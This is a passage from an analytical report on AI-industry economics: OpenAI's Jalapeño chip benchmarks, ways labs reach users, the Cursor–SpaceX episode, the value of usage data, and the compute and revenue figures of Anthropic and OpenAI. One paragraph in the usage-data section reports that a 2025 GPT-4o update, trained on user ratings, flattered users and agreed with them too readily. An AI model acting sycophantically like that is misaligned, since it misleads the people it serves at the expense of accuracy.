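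OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño had up to 104 times the throughput of Nvidia's system on DeepSeek R1. That figure compares the two at the fastest response speed the Nvidia system could reach, where the Nvidia system does very little work per kilowatt. It matters to customers who will pay for that speed, but it is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary use.

OpenAI's power figures are the chips' official ratings: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying throughput per watt by these ratings gives the throughput of each chip. On GPT-OSS, one Jalapeño did about 11% more work than one GB200. On DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, it did 17% and 23% less than one GB300. Jalapeño's advantage at peak throughput therefore comes mostly from using about half the power. Since one Jalapeño doesn't always replace one Nvidia chip, a firm checking the break-even rule should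 count the work its chips do, not the number of chips.

Using the chips' power ratings rather than the power of the whole system probably didn't distort the result much. A Jalapeño system draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch AI's figure for a GB200 is 2.09 kilowatts. The ratio between these figures is almost the same as the ratio between the official ratings.

### What the benchmark leaves out

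Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers and they did not run the full suite. Each test used a single request with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An agent makes many requests, and the system has to store and retrieve a growing record of its work. SemiAnalysis has a separate benchmark for agents, AgentX, but had seen no Jalapeño results on it. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for newer and larger models than those OpenAI tested.

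OpenAI's comparison also left out AMD. SemiAnalysis's *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* gives a peak of about 45,000 tokens per second for AMD's chip, while OpenAI's figures imply about 60,000 for Jalapeño. Including AMD would probably not have changed the ranking.

The choice of Nvidia chip matters more. Blackwell was the widely available generation, but Nvidia was starting to ship its successor, Rubin, which uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the results Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt but about the same output per dollar.

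If the cost is equal, the saving in the break-even rule is zero. OpenAI may still be able to improve on that, because the Rubin results used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not yet use it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which can cut the cost of a token to between a third and a fifth of what it was. But Nvidia will have more than a year to improve Rubin's software before OpenAI has Jalapeño in large numbers. It is too early to say that the chip will save OpenAI money.

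### Where Jalapeño stands in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI may install about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by SoftBank. *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026) places the site near Austin, Texas, and adds that OpenAI is discussing other sites. If all 300 megawatts reached the racks, they could power about 240,000 chips. The companies have not announced a deal, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

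As of August, OpenAI planned to start using the Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026, but The Information's sources don't expect large shipments until late 2027. A first deployment this winter would therefore be small and mainly test whether the chips are reliable.

Raising money for the chips is a large task in itself. Now Finance's *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion to finance OpenAI's custom chips. For the Texas site, SB Energy wants to borrow billions of dollars, and lenders have discussed interest rates in the high teens. If it borrowed $3 billion at 18%, rather than the 9% on Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, the extra interest would be $270 million a year, or about $1,100 for each of the 240,000 chips. Over five years, that exceeds the $5,000 saving in the example. The lenders may be worried about OpenAI or SB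 Energy rather than the chip, but OpenAI would probably still pay the extra interest through its rent.

### Google and Amazon compared with Microsoft and Meta

Google and Amazon have got further with their own chips partly because they also supply them to other companies. Anthropic ordered around one million of Google's TPUs, buying some and renting others through Google's cloud, according to The Decoder. That order alone is ten times the break-even number in the example.

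Amazon has used low prices to attract customers to Trainium. McLaughlin and Gardizy report in *Amazon Undercuts Nvidia With Aggressive AI Chip Discounts* that Amazon offered a longtime cloud customer Trainium servers for much less than Nvidia ones. The investor blog UncoverAlpha attributes much of Trainium's low cost per token to Amazon accepting very low margins. A low price helps keep the servers in use, but it passes much of the saving on to the customer, which may be a competitor such as Anthropic. In June 2026 Amazon was also exploring sales of Trainium to other companies' data centres. Digital Applied (2026) sees obstacles in customers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and in a manufacturing pipeline that gives Nvidia priority.

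Microsoft and Meta started their programmes well before OpenAI, but Shan and colleagues say that neither has made a successful start. Both companies have plenty of money and enough work for a large number of chips, so scale alone isn't enough. Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January 2026. According to UncoverAlpha, it was later negotiating with TSMC for more than 300,000 of the next version for delivery in 2027. That volume would cover the cost of the example design three times over, provided that Microsoft's engineers can keep the chips busy. Meta designs its own MTIA chips, yet Kellogg (2025) noted in *Bluesky Thread* that a SemiAnalysis article from November 2025 listed Meta among the TPU's new customers.

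### Fitting models and chips to each other

Many current models contain "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the tokens. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel explains that DeepSeek designed its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the resulting model runs poorly on TPUs. DeepSeek got some of the benefit of designing a model and chip together without helping to design the chip, but it also became more dependent on Nvidia.

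OpenAI could have tailored its chip to its own models, but it chose a more general design that also runs DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models well. This protects OpenAI if its next models are very different. It also means the published results aren't evidence that tailoring the chip to OpenAI's models gives an advantage. OpenAI says the chip's lead is larger on its own frontier models, but has published no figures for them.

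The benefit of having both teams in one company may be clearest in software. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped get the three public models running well within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code. Shan and colleagues think this could end the protection that CUDA gives Nvidia. If so, labs would find it easier to use AMD's chips, TPUs and Trainium as well, and have less need to design their own.

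### Paying less for other companies' chips

As in the double-margin example, a firm that can threaten to use its own chip may pay less for other companies' chips, even if it installs very few of its own. A laboratory that buys a million chips at $25,000 each needs a discount of only 2% to recover $500 million. Nvidia could afford a much larger discount, since 30% off a $35,000 B200 would still leave the price about $18,000 above the estimated manufacturing cost.

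The best evidence that such threats work concerns Google's chip, the TPU, rather than OpenAI's. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before using any TPUs. The Decoder described this as a negotiated discount, but SemiAnalysis argued that Nvidia prefers to invest in its customers because price cuts would alarm its shareholders. The 30% may therefore represent OpenAI's total gain from its relationship with Nvidia rather than a discount on its invoices. Nvidia also had other reasons to support a very large customer, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the threat to buy TPUs.

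No comparable figure exists yet for Jalapeño. In August Friar called it a "credible first-party path" and linked a choice of suppliers to "pricing discipline", but gave no prices. Faisal reports that Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for OpenAI's lease at another SB Energy site, in southern Ohio. That fits SemiAnalysis's idea that Nvidia offers financial help instead of discounts, though Nvidia may simply want the site filled with its chips. Better evidence would be a fall in the price OpenAI pays for Nvidia's chips relative to similar buyers without their own chip.

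The threat is also weaker during a shortage. Nvidia has little reason to give OpenAI a discount if another customer will pay full price for the same chips, and it knows that OpenAI can't replace many of them before late 2027. A laboratory can get some of the same bargaining power without designing chips, as Anthropic does by running Claude on chips from several makers.

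## Reaching users through apps, APIs and other firms' platforms

A cheaper chip pays off only if people use the model that runs on it. A laboratory can reach paying users by six main routes, and large laboratories use several at once.

| Route | Who owns the customer relationship | Who else takes a margin | What the laboratory can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | The laboratory | The app store, on subscriptions bought through a phone | What people ask, how they rate answers and whether they come back |
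| Its API | The laboratory has the developer, and the developer has the user | The developer | What the developer's software sends, but often not what the user does with the reply |
| A hyperscaler's cloud | Mostly the cloud company | The cloud company | How much customers use, and little about who they are |
| An existing product, such as search or office software | The product's owner | The product's owner, unless it also owns the laboratory | A great deal if one company owns both, otherwise little |
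| Staff who install systems for large customers | Whoever sends the staff | A consultancy, if it does the work | How a particular business operates |
| Devices | The device's maker | Component makers and shops | How people use the assistant away from a screen |

### Who has the customer

A laboratory with its own app sets the price and can change the product overnight. On phones, it still depends on Apple and Google, which have charged commissions of up to 30% on subscriptions bought inside an app. Advertisers may also pay instead of users. OpenAI has tested advertisements in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan in the company's prospectus to sell them.

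An API gives an AI firm less information than an app does, but each customer can bring in a lot of revenue. Anthropic charges by the token, and an agent that reads files, runs tests and checks its own work makes many requests for one task. Revenue can therefore grow much faster than the number of users. The developer who builds on the API decides what its users pay and which model they get.

Cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A company that already buys from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill without a new contract or security review. Amazon benefits from such a sale as Anthropic's reseller, supplier and shareholder (Fortune, 2026).

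The 48% includes money that Anthropic doesn't keep. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. If a customer spent $100 on Claude and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue. OpenAI has a different problem on Azure, where it no longer gets a share of Microsoft's sales.

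A firm that puts its model in a product people already use doesn't have to find users elsewhere. Google can put Gemini into Search, Android, Chrome and its office software. Microsoft has Windows and Microsoft 365, but it has relied on other laboratories for its best models. Those laboratories are in a weak position, because few people writing a document in Word know which model they are using. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* suggests that Microsoft's own MAI models, which are behind the frontier, could serve as faster and cheaper substitutes. Microsoft could switch some work to them without losing the customer.

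Large organisations often need someone to connect a model to old databases and rewrite procedures around it. OpenAI has "forward deployed engineers" who work inside customers' businesses, more like consultants than software sellers. These engineers are expensive, but their work helps the laboratory learn which parts of a job the model still gets wrong. Anthropic leaves much of this work to other firms. According to Sacra, it committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to training and supporting partners. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, though many of them may rarely use it, and PwC builds it into projects for clients. The consultancies then manage the relationship with the client and can later recommend a different model.

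Devices are OpenAI's most speculative route to users. In 2025 it bought io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. A successful device would free OpenAI from depending on phones whose makers run rival assistants, take commissions and decide what an app may see or hear. But OpenAI would also have to handle manufacturing, unsold stock and repairs, which is very different from training models. Friar includes "AI-native devices" in her description of OpenAI's integrated system, but her evidence concerns chips and models, and there is no basis yet for saying that OpenAI has its own hardware distribution channel.

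### Comparing the user figures

The three best-known laboratories publish measures of reach that don't match.

| Product or firm | Published figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1 billion | August 2026 | Weekly users |
| Gemini app | More than 1 billion | August 2026 | Monthly users |
| Anthropic | $13.1 billion, about 80% of revenue | First half of 2026 | Usage fees, mostly from businesses |

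Weekly and monthly user figures count everyone who used a product at least once in that period. If 40 people use an assistant every week of a four-week month, and 60 others use it in only one week each, spread evenly, the assistant has 100 monthly users but only 55 weekly users (the 40 regulars and 15 of the others).

A product with 1 billion monthly users could average anywhere from 250 million weekly users, if each person used it in only one week out of four, to 1 billion, if everyone used it every week. ChatGPT's billion is a weekly count, which is harder to reach than the same monthly count, but nobody can calculate its lead over Gemini without knowing how often people use Gemini.

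If one product's weekly user count is higher than another's monthly count, it must be ahead on both measures. OpenAI may be ahead of Gemini in this way, since its *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. However, that total may cover more than ChatGPT, and Gemini's monthly count, given only as "more than 1 billion", could be higher than 1.2 billion. The companies may also differ in what they count as use. Neither figure includes everyone who uses a model inside another product, such as a search engine.

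Anthropic's figure measures money, so it gives almost no indication of how many people use Claude. It is also a slightly imprecise measure of enterprise sales, since Kahn describes the $13.1 billion as fees from enterprise customers who pay by usage, which leaves out business subscriptions. Sacra's split for the first nine months is similar, with 79% from usage and 21% from subscriptions.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from a relatively small number of organisations. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, and together they provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of roughly $230 each, which is close to the $240 price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month.

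Anthropic sells Claude partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rivals that also train their own models. About 60% of its usage fees in the first half of 2026 came through these three companies, assuming they charged for all their Claude sales by usage.

### Selling to a company you compete with

Cloud providers sell a laboratory's models while competing with it. A laboratory can also end up competing with its customers. It might sell a software company access to its models, see that the company's software is popular and launch a similar product. The software company would then depend on a competitor for its main input.

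A company that builds coding tools on Anthropic's models may struggle to match Anthropic's own subscription prices. If a programmer's agent reads 50 million tokens and writes 2 million in a month, the company would pay Anthropic $240 at the list prices Sacra gives for Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written). Anthropic sells Max plans for $100 or $200 a month. If one of those plans allowed the same amount of work, the company would have to charge more than Anthropic or lose money on the customer.

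That example exaggerates the gap for many users, because agents often reread the same files and Anthropic charges less for repeated input. A large buyer may also negotiate a discount. But the tool company still has to cover Anthropic's margin as well as its own. Competition authorities may treat some versions of this arrangement as unlawful, depending on how much choice the buyer has.

A company that buys access to a model can retaliate by switching suppliers if its supplier starts competing with it. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Anthropic lost revenue, but Spellbook gained only limited protection because OpenAI could enter the same market. A buyer is safer if it can switch quickly between several models or run one itself.

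### Cursor as customer, competitor and subsidiary

Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, went through every stage of this conflict. It let programmers send requests to models from several laboratories, and it became one of Anthropic's largest customers. A press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki attributes about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The $4 billion must be an annual rate from 2025, because Anthropic took in only $1.2 billion in the first half of that year.

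Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its first Codex coding agent in April. Both companies were selling models to Cursor while competing with it for programmers. They could compete without building an editor like Cursor's, because an agent that completes a whole task can make the editor less important.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on Cursor and Copilot. Its five largest customers together provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, less than those two alone had provided earlier.

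Cursor responded by making its own model, Composer 2.5. It started with Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot had published, and trained it further on data from programmers' use of the editor. According to TechTalks, programmers use Composer 2.5 for routine work and save the expensive frontier models for harder problems. Having the weights gave Cursor some protection that a contract could not, because Moonshot can't take them back even if it stops publishing new models. Cursor still depended on someone else to pay for the original training.

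*SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two companies signed a binding agreement in June, with SpaceX paying entirely in shares. The purchase took effect when Anysphere, Cursor's developer, became a wholly owned subsidiary on 14 August, although some accounts date it to June (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). By 14 August, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's laboratory in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

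SpaceX, which bought Cursor for $60 billion, had far more compute than a maker of code editors could have bought for itself. Cursor said the deal would give it "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*), but this is almost certainly wrong, since Google and Meta each own more. SpaceX gained a popular product through which to sell Grok, and a use for its computers if outside customers stop renting them.

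The purchase soon put Cursor's supply of models from other firms in doubt. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for.

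OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX, which now owns Twitter and xAI, to follow its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cited the need to control how customers used its next model, Astra, which has strong hacking abilities.

These reasons are serious, but they are also convenient for a company that sells Codex. The timing somewhat supports OpenAI's account, since it had supplied Cursor for more than a year while competing with it and acted only after SpaceX took over. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* linked the decision to the long feud between Altman and Musk, which would explain the timing just as well.

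Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell played down the loss, saying that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). They could have mattered more than that. If a request to an OpenAI model cost five times as much as the average request to other models, 5% of the traffic would be about 21% of Cursor's spending on AI requests. Those requests might also include the hardest work, for which programmers were least willing to accept a substitute.

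OpenAI has since reversed its decision to cut off Cursor. In *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, Constantin (2026) reported on 3 December that OpenAI had made a new deal with SpaceX to keep its models in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. The new contract may give OpenAI better ways to enforce its terms, or OpenAI may have decided that it would rather have the customers. Either way, OpenAI was willing to do business with SpaceX despite distrusting it.

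For a company that builds on another firm's model, the notice period and the change-of-control clause turned out to matter as much as the price. Cursor had 76 days to prepare and several other models to offer. A start-up that had built its software around its only supplier's model would have had much more trouble.

SpaceX does business with two of its competitors. It sells OpenAI's models to programmers while competing with OpenAI's Codex, and it rents Anthropic machines that run Claude while competing with Claude Code.

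### Whether usage improves the models

One reason for a firm to own an app is the belief that use improves its model. Friar includes this effect in a loop from products to research but doesn't measure it. TechTalks makes a stronger claim, calling Google's version an "unbeatable data flywheel", but doesn't measure the improvement either.

Usage can help a firm improve its models in several ways, only some of which involve training on people's conversations. Staff may notice that users abandon a certain kind of task and decide to improve the model's performance on it. They may use real questions as test cases. They can also train a model on users' ratings, or on what users did next, such as keeping or deleting a piece of code.

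OpenAI provided early evidence that real users' questions are useful for training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) took many of their prompts from people trying out OpenAI's API. Hired contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts and ranked the model's answers to others, and the researchers trained models on both. Evaluators preferred the answers of one of these models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

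That was a large improvement, but users mostly supplied the questions, while paid contractors supplied the judgments. A rival with few users could also hire contractors and collect realistic questions. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for training on human preferences than for the idea that a billion users give a firm an advantage nobody can match.

Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It describes training the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor rewarded the model when programmers accepted a suggestion and penalised it when they rejected one, then released the new version and collected fresh data within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

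This worked because each suggestion got a quick and fairly clear response from the programmer. When a laboratory sells through an API, it receives the request and sends back the code, but only the editor's owner sees whether the programmer keeps it. Anthropic and OpenAI can see this themselves through Claude Code and Codex.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that programmers produced better software. Part of the gain may have come from making fewer doubtful suggestions, which was one of Cursor's aims. The evidence for Composer is even weaker, because its abilities come partly from Kimi. To separate Kimi's contribution from the effect of its own usage data, Cursor would have to publish a comparison of models trained from Kimi with and without that data.

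Training on user ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened other signals that held flattery in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please them can learn to agree at the expense of accuracy.

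Data from additional users also brings diminishing returns. To halve the random error in an average rating, a firm needs four times as many ratings. For common requests, a laboratory with 100 million ratings knows little more than one with 10 million. But the larger laboratory has an advantage in rare tasks. If one conversation in ten million concerns a particular obscure program, 1 billion conversations will contain about 100 examples, while 50 million will contain about five.

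### What privacy terms allow

The laboratories can't train on everything that passes through their servers. OpenAI may train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Since March 2023 it has excluded data sent through its API from training unless the customer agrees to share it, and it makes a similar promise for its business versions of ChatGPT.

Anthropic used to leave most consumer conversations out of training. In August 2025 it changed its terms and began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for permission to train on new chats and coding sessions. It said it would keep data for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they did not. The change did not cover its business plans, its API or Claude sold through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

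Businesses have good reason to insist on such limits because their prompts may contain source code, contracts or patients' records. A laboratory that demanded more data could lose more in sales than the data was worth. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the company's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026, when its growth slowed.

These terms weaken the loop most at firms that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic gets about four fifths of its revenue from usage fees, and by default it can't train on most of the traffic behind them. It can still see how much customers use each model, hear their complaints and study results they choose to share. For training data it depends much more on individual subscribers who give permission, and their work may differ a lot from that of a bank or a hospital. OpenAI and Google have far more consumers to learn from,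 but training a model on requests for recipes and help with emails, even from a billion people, won't necessarily teach it to audit a company's accounts.

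## Checking whether revenue can carry research and compute

A laboratory's revenue from apps, APIs and clouds has to cover the computing used both to serve customers and to do research. The same chip may answer customers' questions today and tomorrow run an experiment for a model that will earn nothing for months. To find out whether the business pays for itself, an outsider first has to see how the firm's accounts split computing costs between the two uses.

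### How one compute bill becomes two costs

Accountants record compute used to answer paying customers' requests as "cost of revenue", and compute used for training and experiments as research and development. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue, so it does not account for the cost of research compute.

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn gives the cost of revenue as $2.4 billion, but all compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

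| What the firm subtracts from revenue | Amount left | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue only | $13.9 billion | 85% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| All operating costs | A loss of $0.7 billion | −4% |

The first figure appeared in the headline of Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It is good evidence against the common suspicion that Anthropic sells Claude for less than it costs to run. But it would describe the whole business only if Anthropic could stop doing research and keep its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Anthropic therefore has to keep training new models to sustain its revenue, so the 45% is the better guide to whether that revenue can cover its compute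 costs.

The 85% margin also leaves out what Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when they resell Claude, because Anthropic records that as a marketing cost. If they kept 20% of the $7.8 billion that came through them, subtracting their share would lower the margin to about 76%.

Some press accounts also say that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research in the first half, but that is more than the company spent on compute for all purposes. The figure is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. Total operating costs were about $17.0 billion, including $2.4 billion for cost of revenue. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that marketing took more than $3 billion. If research and development took $9.7 billion, a little under $2 billion remains for administration and everything else, which is plausible.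 On that reading, research compute was about $6.5 billion.

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of whether its revenue can carry research and compute. The loss was $80.7 billion in the first half, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can exchange for shares. These instruments gain value when the company does, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense even though no cash leaves the company.

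### How three laboratories divide their compute

Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, if all of its cost of revenue was compute. Downing (2026) similarly estimates the share at less than a third in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The same calculation gives about 44% for the first half of 2025. Serving costs more than doubled over that year, but research spending grew much faster.

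OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between serving and research in 2025. This excludes the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks these may add around 25% to OpenAI's total, in which case serving took about 60% of the compute behind OpenAI's models. Anthropic's figures already include such machines, so the gap between the two laboratories is wider than it first appears.

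**Google** has published no such split. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that about 38% of DeepMind's compute was in Google Cloud at the end of 2025, mostly answering business customers' requests. Serving Gemini app users took additional compute, so the total serving share was probably higher.

A high research share can mean a firm is investing heavily in its future or has few customers. Anthropic's share rose while its sales grew fourteenfold, so a lack of customers cannot explain the rise.

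### The revenue-to-compute ratio

Because the split is uncertain, it helps to divide revenue by all compute spending, a measure that doesn't depend on the split. Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency" and gives 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The rounded figures, $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute spending, give 2.07.

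| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.43 billion | 0.09 |
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $2.1 billion | 0.67 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.71 |

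*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives the 2023 revenue figure, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives the 2023 compute figure. The approximate figures are calculated from growth rates and half-year totals.

A ratio above 1 means that revenue covers compute, but a firm also has to pay for staff, marketing and rent. Anthropic's operating costs in the second quarter were $10.6 billion, so it needed a ratio of about 1.9 to break even. It made an operating profit of $974 million. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that this was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the past seven.

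The second-quarter figures can be used for a simple stress test. The rows with extra usage assume that 30% of the compute serves customers.

| Case | Revenue | Compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.07 |
| Prices fall 30%, usage doesn't change | $8.1 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.45 |
| Prices fall 30%, usage rises 43% | $11.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 1.84 |
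| The same, and each request needs 30% less compute | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.07 |
| Compute doubles, revenue doesn't change | $11.6 billion | $11.2 billion | 1.04 |
| Compute doubles, revenue doubles too | $23.2 billion | $11.2 billion | 2.07 |

In the second row, Anthropic's operating profit would become a loss of about $2.5 billion, or somewhat less because the cloud companies' share of sales would also shrink. The next two rows show that a price cut need not hurt the firm. If lower prices bring in enough extra work and better software makes that work cheaper to do, the firm ends up where it started and its customers get 43% more for the same money. A price cut is much more dangerous when a competitor forces it and the firm has no cost savings to offset it.

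### What happened in the third quarter

Anthropic's third quarter was a milder version of the doubling test, with compute spending rising by 77%. Revenue had to reach about $20.5 billion to keep the ratio of revenue to compute spending at 2.07, but it reached $17.0 billion. Rijo gives the resulting operating loss as $567 million.

Part of that loss is less worrying than it looks because Anthropic's costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted margin, which also excludes pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%.

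However, the ratio fell largely because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, at much more than its long-term price. Donations played no part in the fall. The company hasn't published the premium it paid. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $1.7 billion less under long contracts, and the ratio would have been 2.06, almost exactly what it was in the spring. If it was 25%, the ratio would have been 1.9, and the rest of the fall would need another explanation.

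Lower prices are one possible cause of a revenue shortfall. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of sales, far below the 30% in the stress test, but it happened in three months.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic must pay most of its suppliers regardless of its revenue, while most of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, customers had contracts committing them to about $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June 2026. That would cover about three months of compute at the July–September 2026 rate of spending. Over the 12 months from October 2026, the company has to pay $70.7 billion under its purchase commitments and leases.

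Revenue without a contract can still be dependable. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much. A company that has rebuilt its procedures around Claude won't drop it quickly. But a customer whose bill has grown ninefold in a year has a strong reason to look for something cheaper, and software that sends requests to several models makes switching easier.

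Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. It has a similar arrangement with Google and Amazon, in which it is the customer. The discount lowers the ratio now but gives Anthropic some protection later.

The payment schedule shows how fast revenue has to grow. After the first $70.7 billion, Anthropic owes about $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year on average. At a ratio of 1.7, it would need:

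- about $120 billion of revenue in the first 12 months, compared with an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter
- about $200 billion a year, on average, from then until the end of 2030

Revenue would meet the first target if it grew about 24% a quarter for a year, and the second if it then grew about 13% a year. It grew 47% in the third quarter, so the first year's target is demanding but within reach. The later years look easier than the headline total suggests.

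That calculation covers only the contracts Anthropic has already signed, and it assumes that payments fall in the same year as the accounting cost. The company will certainly order more. You finds that its compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and at that pace it would spend well over $70.7 billion in the next 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments lies outside the published total.

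Anthropic's large reserve would give it time to adjust if revenue fell. At the end of September, before its public share sale, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If revenue dropped to half its third-quarter level and stayed there, and Anthropic held its other cash costs to $5 billion a quarter, the reserve would last a little under two years. The company would then find it hard to delay a model that might bring customers back.

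### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the writer Ed Zitron published its audited figures for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. The figures, as given in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI's net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion, and as at Anthropic, it came mostly from revaluing financial instruments.

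OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, more than its revenue, so it would have lost money even if serving ChatGPT had cost nothing. Close to half of all its costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and one of its main shareholders.

OpenAI's revenue-to-compute ratio for 2025 was about 0.80, based on reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. Anthropic's was about 0.6 that year, but two quarters later it had more than tripled. A single year's ratio is therefore weak evidence about a firm growing this fast, and comparing OpenAI in 2025 with Anthropic in 2026 would be a mistake.

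OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion. The company would need $40 billion of revenue to keep its ratio of revenue to compute spending at 0.80, and about $86 billion to match Anthropic's third-quarter ratio.

### Companies that pay for AI from other profits

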